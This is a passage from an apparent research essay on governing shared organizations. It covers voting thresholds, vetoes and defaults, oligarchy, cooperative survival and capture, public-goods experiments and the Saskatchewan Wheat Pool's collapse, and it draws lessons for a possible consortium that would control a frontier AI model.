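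Real members can also amend a proposal or compensate those who object to it. The arithmetic doesn't include this bargaining, which should save some proposals. But when every member's consent is essential, each has a reason to hold out for better terms, and this adds to the influence costs of running the organization. The note also reports a survey in which people who worked at international organizations rated those with consensus rules as worse at solving problems. The survey measured perceptions, but its result is consistent with the arithmetic.

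### Supermajorities and the default outcome

A supermajority rule sets the threshold for passing a motion above half the votes but below all of them. The legal scholars Posner and Sykes, whom rosehadshar quotes, describe a trade-off in choosing that threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach because more states must agree, but it makes exploitation less likely because the majority can outvote fewer states. Even a small increase can make decisions much harder to reach. Petróczy finds that about half of all possible coalitions in the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors could pass a motion at a threshold of 50 percent, but only 26 percent could at 58 percent.

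The threshold also determines how many votes it takes to block a motion. If a motion needs *q* votes out of 100, any members who together hold 101 − *q* can stop it, and they are called a *blocking coalition*. It takes 50 votes to block a motion that needs 51, 34 to block one that needs 67, and 16 to block one that needs 85. *De Facto Control* (2017) gives the simplest case, a company with two shareholders who hold 51 and 49 percent. The larger shareholder controls everything if decisions need 51 percent, but neither can act without the other if they need 67 percent. A higher threshold therefore makes it harder for a large member to pass what it wants and easier for it to block what the others want.

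A power index can obscure a member's ability to block decisions alone, as the International Monetary Fund's rules show. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes on the Board of Governors. By Petróczy's calculations, its share of power is 23.26 percent when a decision needs half the votes and 2.90 percent when it needs 85 percent. Japan's share is also 2.90 percent under the 85 percent rule, although it has 6.14 percent of the votes and, unlike the United States, cannot block a decision alone. The shares are equal because few coalitions reach 85 percent, and most of those that do exceed it by so little that they would also fail without Japan. Felsenthal and Machover make a related criticism of measures that report only relative shares. In a committee of seven equals, each member has a seventh of the power under either majority rule or unanimity. But if the others vote at random, a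 member's vote decides the result 31 percent of the time under majority rule and less than 2 percent of the time under unanimity.

Who benefits from a veto depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens if a vote fails or never takes place. Changes to the International Monetary Fund's quotas, which largely determine members' votes, need 85 percent of the vote. If a vote fails, the existing quotas stay. According to rosehadshar, the United States now has too many votes, and China and Europe too few, but the 85 percent rule blocks a correction, so deadlock favours the United States.

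The same votes can produce opposite results under different defaults. Suppose six of seven members want to withdraw a shared AI model, one wants to keep it in use, and every decision must be unanimous. If the charter keeps the model available until the members agree to withdraw it, the one member can keep it in use. If permission expires every year unless the members agree to renew it, any one of the other six can end its use by refusing to renew. A unanimity rule therefore protects a minority only if that minority prefers the default.

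Budgets work in a similar way. If last year's budget continues when members fail to agree, members who are content with it can refuse every change. If funding stops instead, the members who need the organization least can demand the most. A charter can also make delay less useful to members who want the default. Intelsat, the satellite consortium, did this by reducing, after 60 days, the support needed for important decisions.

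Founders have to persuade members to join, so they can't always choose the voting rule that would work best. States readily accept unanimity because nobody can outvote them, and powerful states like votes weighted in their favour. According to rosehadshar, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting.

### The officials who run things between votes

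Members can also lose control to the people they appoint. The sociologist Robert Michels made the classic argument in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing mainly on Germany's Social Democrats and other socialist organizations committed to democracy. A large membership cannot meet every day, so it delegates the work to officials. The officials gain expertise and contacts, and control the organization's money and newspapers, while most members stay away from meetings. Because their income and standing depend on their posts, the officials use these advantages to stay in office. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy".

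Kaswan's *Cooperatives and the Question of Democracy* describes a similar sequence, drawn from the literature on degeneration. At first, committed founders make decisions together in assemblies. As the business becomes secure, members lose interest and managers gain influence. Power then moves to the board, which managers may effectively control, and in the last stage managers control everything. Kaswan knew of no empirical research on how many members vote or attend meetings, and supplemented the literature with personal experience. Of three credit unions Kaswan had joined, only one actively promoted its annual meeting.

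The best-known exception to Michels's law is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union that Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two lasting parties competed for office, and incumbents regularly lost. The union's local branches were strong and older than the central organization. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time with one another, so they could discuss union politics in clubs and among friends, without going through the leadership. Printing offered good enough pay and status that a defeated official could return to it without losing much of either. Members also had fairly similar interests, which kept party competition from splitting the union.

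Lipset and his colleagues thought this combination was rare, so their study qualifies Michels's law without overturning it. A consortium of states would meet some of the conditions, because each government has its own money, experts and channels of communication, and a delegate who loses a vote can usually return to another post at home. A cooperative with millions of users would have much more trouble meeting them, because most members would know one another only through the organization. Even well-resourced delegates would depend on the laboratory's staff for much of what they knew about an unreleased model, including whether it was safe to release.

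## Large-sample studies of survival, conversion and capture

Cooperatives closed less often than other firms in Uruguay and Portugal, which have the best records of firm closures. If members' incentives left cooperatives short of money and effort, cooperatives should have closed more often.

### Closures

A raw count of closures can mislead because a firm founded last year has had little time to fail. Economists therefore estimate the *hazard*, the chance that a firm still in business will close in the next month or year. A hazard ratio of 0.7 means that if 10 of every 100 ordinary firms close in a year, 7 of every 100 comparable cooperatives do.

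Burdín compared new worker-managed firms in Uruguay with new conventional firms in the same industries. In *Scale, Scope and Survival*, Monteiro and Stewart (2013) compared Portuguese cooperatives of every kind with companies and sole proprietorships, leaving out farming and fishing.

| | Uruguay | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1997–2009 | 1995–2007 |
| Cooperatives | 223 new worker-managed firms | About 1,100 in an average year |
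| Comparison group | 28,902 new conventional firms | About 240,000 firms in an average year |
| Before most adjustments | 40 percent of cooperatives closed, against 53 percent of other firms | Hazard ratio of 0.43 |
| After adjusting for industry, size and other differences | Hazard ratio of 0.71 | Hazard ratio of 0.77 |

The adjustments matter a lot in Portugal, where the average cooperative was 25 years old and the average ordinary firm was less than nine. Many of those cooperatives opened long before 1995 and were in the data only because they had already survived. When Monteiro and Stewart kept only firms founded during the study and controlled for their characteristics, the cooperatives' advantage was no longer statistically significant, though it did not reverse. Anyone planning to start a collective should be compared with new firms, so the Portuguese result is weaker than it first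 appears.

Burdín followed every firm from its founding, which avoids this problem. But his overall result came from services, where the hazard was 46 percent lower for worker-managed firms. He found no significant difference in manufacturing and transport. He points out that service firms need less physical capital, and in theory worker control does best where little capital is required. *What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, a review of the international evidence, reports that worker cooperatives are not necessarily less capital-intensive than other businesses, but those in Uruguay were. The Portuguese data included an average of only seven cooperatives a year supplying electricity, gas or water. Neither country offers much evidence about cooperatives with very expensive equipment, let alone anything like a laboratory that trains frontier models.

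Long survival could also be a bad sign, because members may keep a hopeless firm open for the jobs it gives them, especially when other jobs are scarce. Burdín tested this by comparing Uruguay's economic crisis of 1999–2002 with the boom of 2004–2007. The cooperatives' survival advantage was slightly larger in the boom, so a shortage of other jobs can't be the main explanation. Steadier employment accounted for about a third of the difference in closures. Pérotin's review of research on worker cooperatives, *The Performance of Workers’ Cooperatives*, reports that they keep employment steadier by tending to cut members' pay in a slump, while ordinary firms cut jobs. A consortium of states or companies pays its members no wages, so it could not protect itself in the same way.

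Neither study can rule out selection effects. Burdín acknowledges that cooperatives may attract unusually motivated workers and may start in industries that suit cooperatives. Groups that never raise enough money to open don't appear in the data.

*Why they can fail*, a cooperative federation's guide, gives a much gloomier estimate, that around half of new cooperatives do not survive their first five years. It gives no source for this figure and no equivalent for other new firms. An earlier study by Pérotin, which Monteiro and Stewart summarize, tracked French firms founded in 1987. After four years, nearly 75 percent of the worker cooperatives were still operating, compared with fewer than 60 percent of conventional firms. If more than 40 percent of ordinary firms close within four years, the federation's five-year figure could be correct without showing that cooperatives are unusually fragile.

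### Cooperatives that survive but change

Only 6 percent of cooperative failures in the Portuguese data were conversions to another legal form, so closure was much more common, at least across cooperatives as a whole. But a cooperative can also keep its legal form while hired workers gradually replace its members, as Ben-Ner's theory predicts.

Pérotin found clear evidence that non-members made up a growing share of the workforce in Israeli worker cooperatives and early American ones. The same thing happened in Estonia, where employees had acquired firms at privatization and managers then kept new employees from becoming shareholders. Researchers looked for this trend in France and Uruguay but did not find it. French cooperatives must divide the workers' share of profits between members and non-members on the same terms, so members have little to gain by hiring outsiders. In Uruguay, a cooperative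 loses tax advantages if it employs too many non-members.

This pattern suggests that membership rules can prevent the change, although the countries differ in many other ways. The researchers also measured only the share of workers who were members, so a cooperative in which every worker was a member but managers made all the decisions would count as healthy.

Large samples also cast doubt on the prediction that members will invest too little. French law makes cooperatives put part of their profits into reserves that no member can withdraw, which should make the horizon problem worse. Pérotin describes a comparison of about 500 French worker cooperatives with some 6,500 other firms in seven industries. The cooperatives' fixed assets grew significantly faster in three industries and showed no significant difference in the other four. The legal minimum may explain part of this, but 60 cooperatives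 in the Italian province of Ravenna consistently reinvested much more than the law required. One explanation is that members who want secure jobs will pay for growth even if they cannot take the money when they leave.

### Capture in the sugar cooperatives of Maharashtra

The federation's guide lists "large users who seek more control" among the causes of failure. Such capture is hard to measure because members who divert money have reason to hide it. In *Inequality, Control Rights, and Rent Seeking* (2001), Banerjee, Mookherjee and colleagues worked out how it would affect prices, factory size and planting, then looked for those effects in 96 sugar cooperatives in the Indian state of Maharashtra between 1971 and 1993.

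Growers owned these factories and had one vote each, however many shares they held. Most members were small growers, but the elected leaders were almost always large growers. Election campaigns were expensive, and a large landowner could enrol relatives as extra members. Large growers also had the connections to get licences and loans from the government. The small growers could not easily sell elsewhere, because each factory had the sole right to buy cane in its area and transport was costly.

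The law required a cooperative to pay every member the same price for cane and forbade it from distributing profits. Large growers had the most cane to sell, but they could still gain from a lower price if they controlled the money the cooperative kept. Suppose cane is worth 10 a tonne after processing costs, and large and small growers each deliver 100 tonnes as a group. At a price of 10, each group receives 1,000. At a price of 9, each receives 900 and the cooperative keeps 200. If the large growers control that 200, they end up with 1,100, including 100 that would otherwise have gone to the small growers.

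The large growers could not pay the money directly to themselves, so they had the cooperatives spend it on temples, schools, colleges and hospitals. Their friends and relatives often owned the construction firms that got the contracts. The leaders controlled the new jobs, could charge high fees for college places, and gained popularity that helped their political careers. Banerjee and colleagues also cite reports of inflated invoices and outright theft. Even without theft, the low cane price was wasteful because it discouraged growers from producing cane.

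The extent of underpayment should depend on the mix of growers. If all of them are large, there is nobody to exploit. As small growers become more numerous, there is more of their cane to underpay for, so the price falls. But they also gain votes, and eventually they have enough influence to push the price back up. The price should therefore follow a U-shape as the proportion of small growers rises. In a simple version of the model, it is

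*p* = *q* × *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *t*), where *t* = (*b* − λ) / (*b* + *g*)

Here *q* is the value of cane after processing costs, *a* measures how strongly output responds to extra labour, *b* is the number of small growers for each large one, and *g* is the size of a large farm relative to a small one. λ is the small growers' combined weight in decisions. If every grower had equal weight, λ would equal *b*, *t* would be zero, and growers would receive the full value of their cane.

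For illustration, let *g* be 4 and *a* be one half, and let λ equal *b*²/(1 + *b*), so that small growers' influence rises faster than their numbers. With one small grower for every two large ones, the price is 93 percent of the cane's value. It falls to 90 percent with two small growers for each large one, and rises to 94 percent with ten.

The data showed the predicted U-shape. Banerjee and colleagues counted farms under two hectares as small and compared prices within the same district as the mix of farms changed over time. The gap between the highest and lowest cane prices was about one-seventh of the average price of sugar. Prices began to recover when small growers made up roughly 60 percent of growers in an area. In eastern Maharashtra, where large landowners had historically dominated, the price fell as the proportion of small growers rose. In the west, where small growers were more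 numerous and had a more independent history, the price dipped at first and then rose with their proportion. Factories also had less crushing capacity where the cane price was low, and the highest predicted capacity across the sample was more than double the lowest.

Poor soil or bad roads might also explain low prices in some areas, but they would have given large growers less reason to plant cane there. Large growers in the east devoted more of their irrigated land to cane as the price fell, and those in the west devoted less as it rose. This pattern makes sense if large growers were earning money from the cooperative in ways the price did not show. The theory also predicts that small growers in the east would plant less as the price fell, but the estimates show a slight increase. Those estimates are imprecise, and the land census took place only five times during the period.

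This is strong but indirect evidence of capture. It comes entirely from cooperatives, so it does not show whether small growers would have done better selling to a private mill. A survival study would not have detected the problem, because cooperatives continued to produce over 90 percent of the state's sugar.

Even if an AI consortium had equal votes and a single price for access, as these cooperatives did, its leading members could benefit through construction contracts, jobs or the location of data centres. The other members would be safer than Maharashtra's small growers if they could buy a comparable model elsewhere.

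### What happens to participation as membership grows

Turnout in cooperatives is largely unmeasured, as Kaswan noted, but how much money members contribute is better documented. *Why Do Cooperatives Fail?* (Cazzuffi and Moradi, 2010) studies all 500 cooperatives that sold cocoa in colonial Ghana between 1930 and 1936. These village societies sold their members' beans and lent members money at much lower rates than moneylenders charged. Members paid for their shares, so the accounts show how contributions changed as a society grew.

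A 1 percent increase in membership reduced capital per member by 0.23 percent. If that relationship held when membership doubled, each member would contribute about 15 percent less on average, but the society's total capital would still rise by about 70 percent. The decline fits Olson's prediction that members of larger groups contribute less. It could also have occurred because richer farmers joined first and poorer ones later. Cazzuffi and Moradi tried to allow for this by giving each society its own trend over time, and the estimated effect of size became larger.

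They still found that growth helped the societies overall, because the benefits of scale outweighed the loss of individual effort. Colonial officials had promoted the cooperatives to farmers with little experience of them, so the sample depends less than most on who chose to start one. But the officials favoured large villages near main roads. The typical society also began with only about a dozen members. That is comparable to a small consortium of states, but we can learn little from it about a cooperative with millions of users.

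Participation seems to affect performance. Early studies that Pérotin reviews covered roughly 150 worker cooperatives in Britain, 550 in France and 150 in Italy. In France and Italy, productivity was higher where more of the workforce were members. In Britain it was not, but there was some evidence that cooperatives with more workers on their boards were more productive. Membership and board representation measure the right to take part in decisions, which members may not have used.

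### Organizations whose members are states

Intergovernmental organizations, which states create by agreement and run together, are the closest large sample for a consortium of governments. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 of them founded since 1815, of which 218, or 39 percent, no longer exist. This is the share for the whole period, not an annual rate, and some of the surviving organizations are young and may yet close.

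It can be hard to say when an international organization has ceased to exist. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives the example of the commissions for the Elbe, Oder and Danube rivers. They never met again after Germany withdrew from the underlying conventions in 1936, but nobody officially dissolved them. A study that counted only formal dissolutions would classify them as surviving.

Large or important organizations appear more likely to survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organizations that have died since 1815, and reports that major organizations die at a considerably lower rate than minor ones. This is encouraging for a well-funded AI consortium, though members might keep a major organization alive because closing it would be costly or embarrassing.

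Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that organizations with large and varied memberships were more likely to survive. This seems to contradict Hansmann, who expects differences among owners to make an organization expensive to run, but both could be right. Members who struggle to agree may also struggle to agree on closing down, and a large organization can lose a few members without losing all its funding. The finding is a correlation, so it does not show that admitting more states would make a consortium last longer. States may form broad organizations mainly for purposes they already agree on.

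Withdrawals are a more specific warning sign. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, report that one in six is followed by the organization's death. They argue that a single departure is unlikely to be the cause, because the remaining members can usually adapt. The danger is greater when several states leave and take a large share of the funding and leadership with them. The departure of a dominant regional power can prompt reform. An AI consortium might be less resilient than these organizations if one member supplied most of the chips or hosted the only data centre, since the others could not replace those quickly.

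Many organizations survive but do little. In 2018 the political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of international economic organizations were functioning. The rest were either dead or what she called "zombies", which continue to exist but make little progress towards their goals. She covered a different set of organizations from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, so the two rates can't be added together. In a later essay, *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), she argues that classifying organizations only as existing or defunct misses much of what happens inside them, and she treats inertia as a separate response to crisis.

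Inactivity would be more dangerous in a consortium that controlled a frontier model, because the model could stay in use with nobody reviewing it.

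## Experiments on groups that vote on shared resources

Records of real organizations rarely show whether a voting rule made members cooperate or whether cooperative people chose that rule. Experimenters can separate these two explanations by assigning rules at random, although the groups they study are small and artificial.

### The public goods game

Most of these experiments build on the *public goods game*. Each of *n* players receives an endowment *e*, and player *i* puts *x*(*i*) of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *m* and divides it equally, so player *i* ends up with

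π(*i*) = *e* − *x*(*i*) + *m* × (*x*(1) + … + *x*(*n*)) / *n*

If *m* is between 1 and *n*, every contribution makes the group as a whole richer but the contributor poorer. *The Enforcement of Moral Boundaries Promotes Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior in Groups* uses a typical version, in which four players each have 20 units and whatever they put in the pot is doubled.

| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
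|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 40 | – | 160 |
| Three | 30 | 50 | 140 |
| One | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| None | – | 20 | 80 |

A player gains 10 by keeping the 20, no matter what the others do, which is an example of Olson's free-rider problem. Real players are less selfish at first. Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, reports that they usually start by contributing 40 to 60 percent. Many are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute as long as others do and give less in later rounds once they notice free riders.

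### Rules that the players chose

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether people follow a rule more readily if they voted for it. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four. In each round, every student played a prisoner's dilemma with one other member of the group. Each player got 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 and the other got 60.

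After ten rounds, the groups voted on a fine that would cut the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 60 to 48. With the fine, cooperation is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, but it has the higher expected payoff only if the player is at least about 94 percent sure that the partner will cooperate. The computer then decided at random whether to follow a group's vote or ignore it and make the choice itself, and told the students which had happened.

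In the next round, 72 percent of students cooperated where their group had chosen the fine, against 50 percent where the computer had imposed it. Part of that gap arose because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters. But everyone had voted, even in groups whose vote the computer ignored, so Dal Bó and colleagues could compare students who had voted the same way. Among supporters of the fine, 82 percent cooperated when the group had chosen it and 58 percent when the computer had imposed it. Among opponents, the rates were 41 and 42 percent.

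The vote therefore improved compliance among the people who won it. The finding for opponents of the fine is less certain, because only 17 of them were in groups that chose it. They cooperated more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but the effect faded. A consortium would have most reason to worry about the members it had outvoted, and the experiment gives little evidence that a vote would improve their compliance for long.

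In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) found the effect again when they reanalysed the 2010 data with a simpler method, but not in a new experiment. Participants in the new experiment added two-digit numbers, and some groups voted on whether to be paid a fixed amount or for each correct answer. Choosing the scheme did not make them work harder. Each person's pay depended only on their own answers, which suggests that a vote helps mainly when people's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. An agreement to hold back a risky AI model is such a case, because each member has more reason to wait if the others will too.

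### Who does the punishing

Rules also need enforcement. In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) ran a public goods game with 1,541 Ugandan farmers from 50 communities. The farmers belonged to marketing cooperatives whose managers try to stop members from selling to middlemen, so they were already familiar with a similar dilemma.

In the experiment Grossman describes, groups of about ten farmers played six rounds. In each round, every player received ten coins, worth roughly half a day's wage, and could contribute to a shared pot, which was then doubled. Some groups had no enforcement. In the others, one player became a monitor after two rounds and could give up a coin to take three from a player who had contributed too little. Some of these groups chose the monitor by lottery, and the rest elected one by secret ballot.

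Groups contributed 15 percent more with a monitor chosen by lottery than with no monitor, and 25 percent more with an elected one. Groups with elected monitors already contributed more than those with lottery-chosen monitors in the first round after the selection, before any monitor had punished anyone.

Voters do not seem to have chosen better monitors than the lottery did. Elected monitors were richer, more educated and more often male, but none of these traits predicted how much the group contributed. They did not punish more players, and they had contributed less than the lottery-chosen monitors before taking the job. But players who lost coins to an elected monitor raised their next contribution by almost a full coin, compared with little more than half a coin under a lottery-chosen one. Grossman concludes that the election gave the monitor legitimacy, meaning that players felt a stronger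 obligation to accept the punishment. In the cooperatives, members who saw their managers as legitimate also cooperated more, though the causation could run in either direction.

These monitors gained nothing by punishing and could not seek re-election. Real leaders often have more at stake, as the sugar barons of Maharashtra did. *Punishment*, a review of research on the subject, describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders' punishments increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee instead of profiting from punishment. *Elections and Collective Action* found that electing clan chiefs in Liberia did not improve most kinds of collective action and reduced contributions to collective projects. An election can add to a monitor's authority, but it is not enough to ensure cooperation.

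Monitors also need to know what members are doing. The Ugandan monitors saw every contribution, but not who made it. *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2015) varied how well players could observe contributions, and found that the success of central punishment depended on how well they could and on whether it avoided punishing cooperators. Monitoring would be much harder for an AI consortium than in these experiments, because members could run a copied model in private.

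Members may still be willing to give someone the power to punish. In an experiment reported in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder et al., 2016), punishment by individual players failed to stop free-riding, but groups sustained cooperation when players could transfer their punishment power to others.

### Votes that bind everyone

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues built a game with an extreme version of the horizon problem, where all the benefits of restraint go to other people. A group of five shares a pool of 100 units, and each member can take up to 20. If the group takes 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group. If it takes more, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80 percent chance that another will follow.

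When members decided individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10, but this did not save the pool. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four still had a full pool, and none did by the fourth group. In another 20 games, each member proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until the games ended.

The voting rule helps because it filters out extreme proposals. If three members want 10 units and two want 20, individual choices add up to 70 and destroy the pool. Under the vote, each member gets the median of 10, so the group takes 50. For a rough calculation, suppose everyone wants either 10 or 20 and 68 percent want 10. The chance that all five members of a random group want 10 is only 15 percent, but the chance that at least three do is 81 percent. Voting also changed what people wanted. With a vote, 88 percent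 proposed 10 or less, which would raise the chance that at least three want 10 or less to 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues attribute this partly to conditional cooperators, who no longer had to fear that others would take more.

The result depended on the vote binding everyone. In a third version, three members were bound by the median of their own votes, while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate long games, and only 1.5 percent of pools lasted fifteen generations, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five members. An agreement among some AI developers would have the same weakness if developers outside it could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

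A binding vote also works only if most members want restraint. If only 40 percent of players wanted to take 10 units, they would form a majority in just 32 percent of five-person groups. In the rest, the rule would force the cooperators to help empty the pool. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) grouped together people who had been uncooperative in a public goods game. These groups contributed a lot under imposed rules with heavy punishments, but not when they voted on the rules themselves.

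Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the game with 415 people online and a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups refilled the pool 17 percent of the time without a vote and 88 percent with one. Hauser took part in both studies, so this is not an independent replication. The two studies differ on why voting works, since most of the improvement in this version came from people changing their behaviour. When Balmford and colleagues applied the median rule in simulations to choices people had made without a vote, the success rate rose only from 19 to 33 percent. It was 90 percent with choices people had made knowing the vote would bind everyone.

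### A danger point that nobody can locate

Hauser's players knew exactly how much they could safely take. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when people don't know this. They had 500 students in Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid each group member €0.05, but if the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Players announced non-binding pledges before they bought.

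In one version, players knew the group needed 150 chips, which it could reach if each member spent €6. In the others, they knew only that the number lay in a range around 150, with every value equally likely. To be sure of having enough, the group had to buy the number of chips at the top of the range.

The last of those chips costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is *w* chips wide, that chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/*w*, which is worth 15/*w* euros to the buyer. Buying it therefore pays only if

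15/*w* ≥ 0.95, or *w* ≤ 15.8

A range of 145 to 155 is narrow enough, while one of 140 to 160 is too wide.

| Chips needed | Value of the last chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
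| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered it, even though the last chip would have saved the ten members a combined €7.50 in expected losses, far more than it cost. Cooperation collapsed only when people were unsure where the danger began; Barrett and Dannenberg report from earlier research that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not affect it.

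*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* also found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. An AI consortium would probably face this kind of uncertainty, since nobody can say precisely which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release.

Binding votes might reduce the harm from not knowing the exact limit. Balmford and colleagues told some groups only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. Groups that voted under this vague limit refilled the pool 85 percent of the time, almost as often as voting groups that knew the limit. Without a vote the rate was 23 percent, slightly higher than with a known limit, and neither difference was statistically significant. But each version of the experiment had only ten pools, and cooperation without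 a vote was already so low that vagueness could hardly reduce it further. In the team's simulations, vagueness lowered the success rate under voting from 90 to 78 percent. The study is good evidence that voting helps when the limit is vague, but it only weakly supports the claim that vagueness does no harm.

### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight features that lasting institutions of this kind tend to share. Garrido-Merchán describes them, and the experiments test some of them.

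| Principle | What it requires | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | Indirect: pools failed when two of five users were outside the vote |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use suit the place and match what members must contribute | Not tested |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Dal Bó, Hauser, and Eriksson and Strimling |
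| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to them | Grossman and Baldassarri |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties grow with the seriousness of the offence | Not tested; the Ugandan fine was always three coins |
| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Not tested |
| Right to organize | Governments do not challenge the members' right to make rules | Not tested |
| Nested layers | Large systems contain smaller self-governing units | Not tested |

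Ostrom derived the principles from case studies, so they describe what successful communities had in common but don't prove that each feature caused the success. The experiments provide causal evidence for collective choice and monitoring, but Eriksson and Strimling's uncooperative groups did worse when they could choose their own rules, and the Ugandan players could elect a monitor but not remove one. None of the principles deals directly with a danger point that members cannot locate.

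Garrido-Merchán uses the principles to classify AI projects. Monitoring, for example, means auditing training data, model behaviour and computing use. The classification is a useful checklist, but it cannot show that projects with more of these features last longer. AI models also differ from fisheries, because copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, whereas one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others. Garrido-Merchán replies, following Ostrom's later work on knowledge, that members can still exhaust the labour and infrastructure that maintain a shared resource.

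### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes in these games were small. The Brown students earned about $25 each, and Balmford's participants could earn a bonus of at most $1. Balmford and colleagues cite evidence that the size of the stakes has limited influence on such games, but we can infer little from it about how a government would vote on a technology it considered vital to its security.

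Players also started with equal endowments and equal votes, so the games cannot show what happens when one member supplies most of the money. And most players acted for themselves, whereas states and firms send delegates. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski et al., 2016), elected representatives played a contribution game on behalf of their subgroups. Voters favoured representatives who exploited other players while pressing them to contribute. Balmford and colleagues cite this as an example of a democratic institution lowering overall cooperation.

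Hauser's groups had no outside rivals, so whatever they left in the pool was still there for the next group. A consortium that delays a model may lose users to a competitor that releases one sooner. The experiment's software also carried out every binding vote automatically, whereas a sovereign state can ignore a vote it has lost and a company can leave. Either would turn a full vote into a partial one, which binds only some members and failed in the experiment.

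Finally, nobody offered to buy the pool. A player who took 20 units gained only 10 more than a player who took a fair share, and many people gave up those 10 units for strangers. A member who votes against selling a cooperative may have to turn down a payment worth many years of benefits.

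## Case histories of cooperatives that collapsed

The Saskatchewan Wheat Pool, Britain's Co-operative Group and the Spanish appliance maker Fagor were all large, long-established cooperatives when their finances collapsed. Each faced a hard market, but that does not explain why they had borrowed or bought so much. Their histories show who made the damaging decisions and how much the members knew at the time.

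### The Saskatchewan Wheat Pool

Farmers formed the Saskatchewan Wheat Pool in the 1920s to sell their wheat together, and by the early 1990s it handled nearly 60 percent of the province's grain. *The Restructuring of the Saskatchewan Wheat Pool* (Fulton and Larson, 2009) reconstructs its decline from published records and 21 interviews with former managers and directors.

The Pool's first difficulty was its ageing membership. By the mid-1980s nearly half the members were approaching retirement, and the Pool needed more than C$100 million to repay their equity. In 1994 the members' delegates voted to convert each farmer's equity into one voting share worth C$25 and non-voting shares for the rest. The non-voting shares began trading on the Toronto Stock Exchange in April 1996, so retiring farmers could sell them to investors. Banks were also willing to lend the Pool much more, because it no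 longer had to repay this equity.

Meanwhile, Canada abolished a long-standing subsidy on grain transport in 1995, and multinational grain companies moved into the west. The Pool's managers decided it had to grow fast or be taken over by a competitor. Between 1996 and 1999 it made about 25 acquisitions, including pig farms, food processors and stakes in grain terminals in Poland and Mexico. It also began building 22 large grain elevators, the depots where farmers deliver their crop, at a cost of C$270 million. Its long-term debt rose from C$97 million to C$540 million, in 2005 dollars. One interviewee recalled that the Pool felt it had a "bottomless pit of money".

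Managers expected that building the elevators would tie up the available construction firms and keep competitors out. Competitors built their own anyway, sometimes a few miles away. In 1998 the Pool paid C$16 million for a farm supply business, Humboldt Flour Mills, mainly to stop a rival from getting it. Managers and directors later said the price was far higher than the business justified.

Losses began in the 1998–99 crop year, and the board asked the chief executive, Don Loewen, to resign in 1999. By 2003 the Pool's share of Saskatchewan's grain had fallen to 33 percent, and its traded shares, which had peaked at C$24.20, were worth C$0.18. In January 2003 the Pool narrowly avoided bankruptcy by restructuring C$405 million of debt, and in 2005 it became an ordinary business corporation.

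The directors who approved all this were farmers elected by the members. Some told Fulton and Larson's interviewers that managers shared information with the board's president that never reached the other directors. Managers replied that they had given the board too much information, if anything, and that the directors didn't know what to ask. Both accounts may be true, but either way, the directors came to depend on the managers to analyze the managers' own proposals.

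The share scheme made supervision even weaker. Farmers stopped receiving payments linked to their use of the Pool, so they had less reason to ask whether its investments were sound. The outside investors had money at stake but no vote. Managers also had to keep more of their plans confidential, because anyone who knew them could have profited by trading the shares. Tradable shares are a standard remedy for the horizon problem, and they did let older members leave with their savings, but they also gave the managers a great deal of money that nobody was watching closely.

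Members could at least see what the Pool was buying. One manager or director said the Humboldt purchase convinced people in rural Saskatchewan that the Pool was out of control. Besides voting, farmers could respond by delivering their grain elsewhere, and their falling loyalty probably contributed to the shortfall in revenue.

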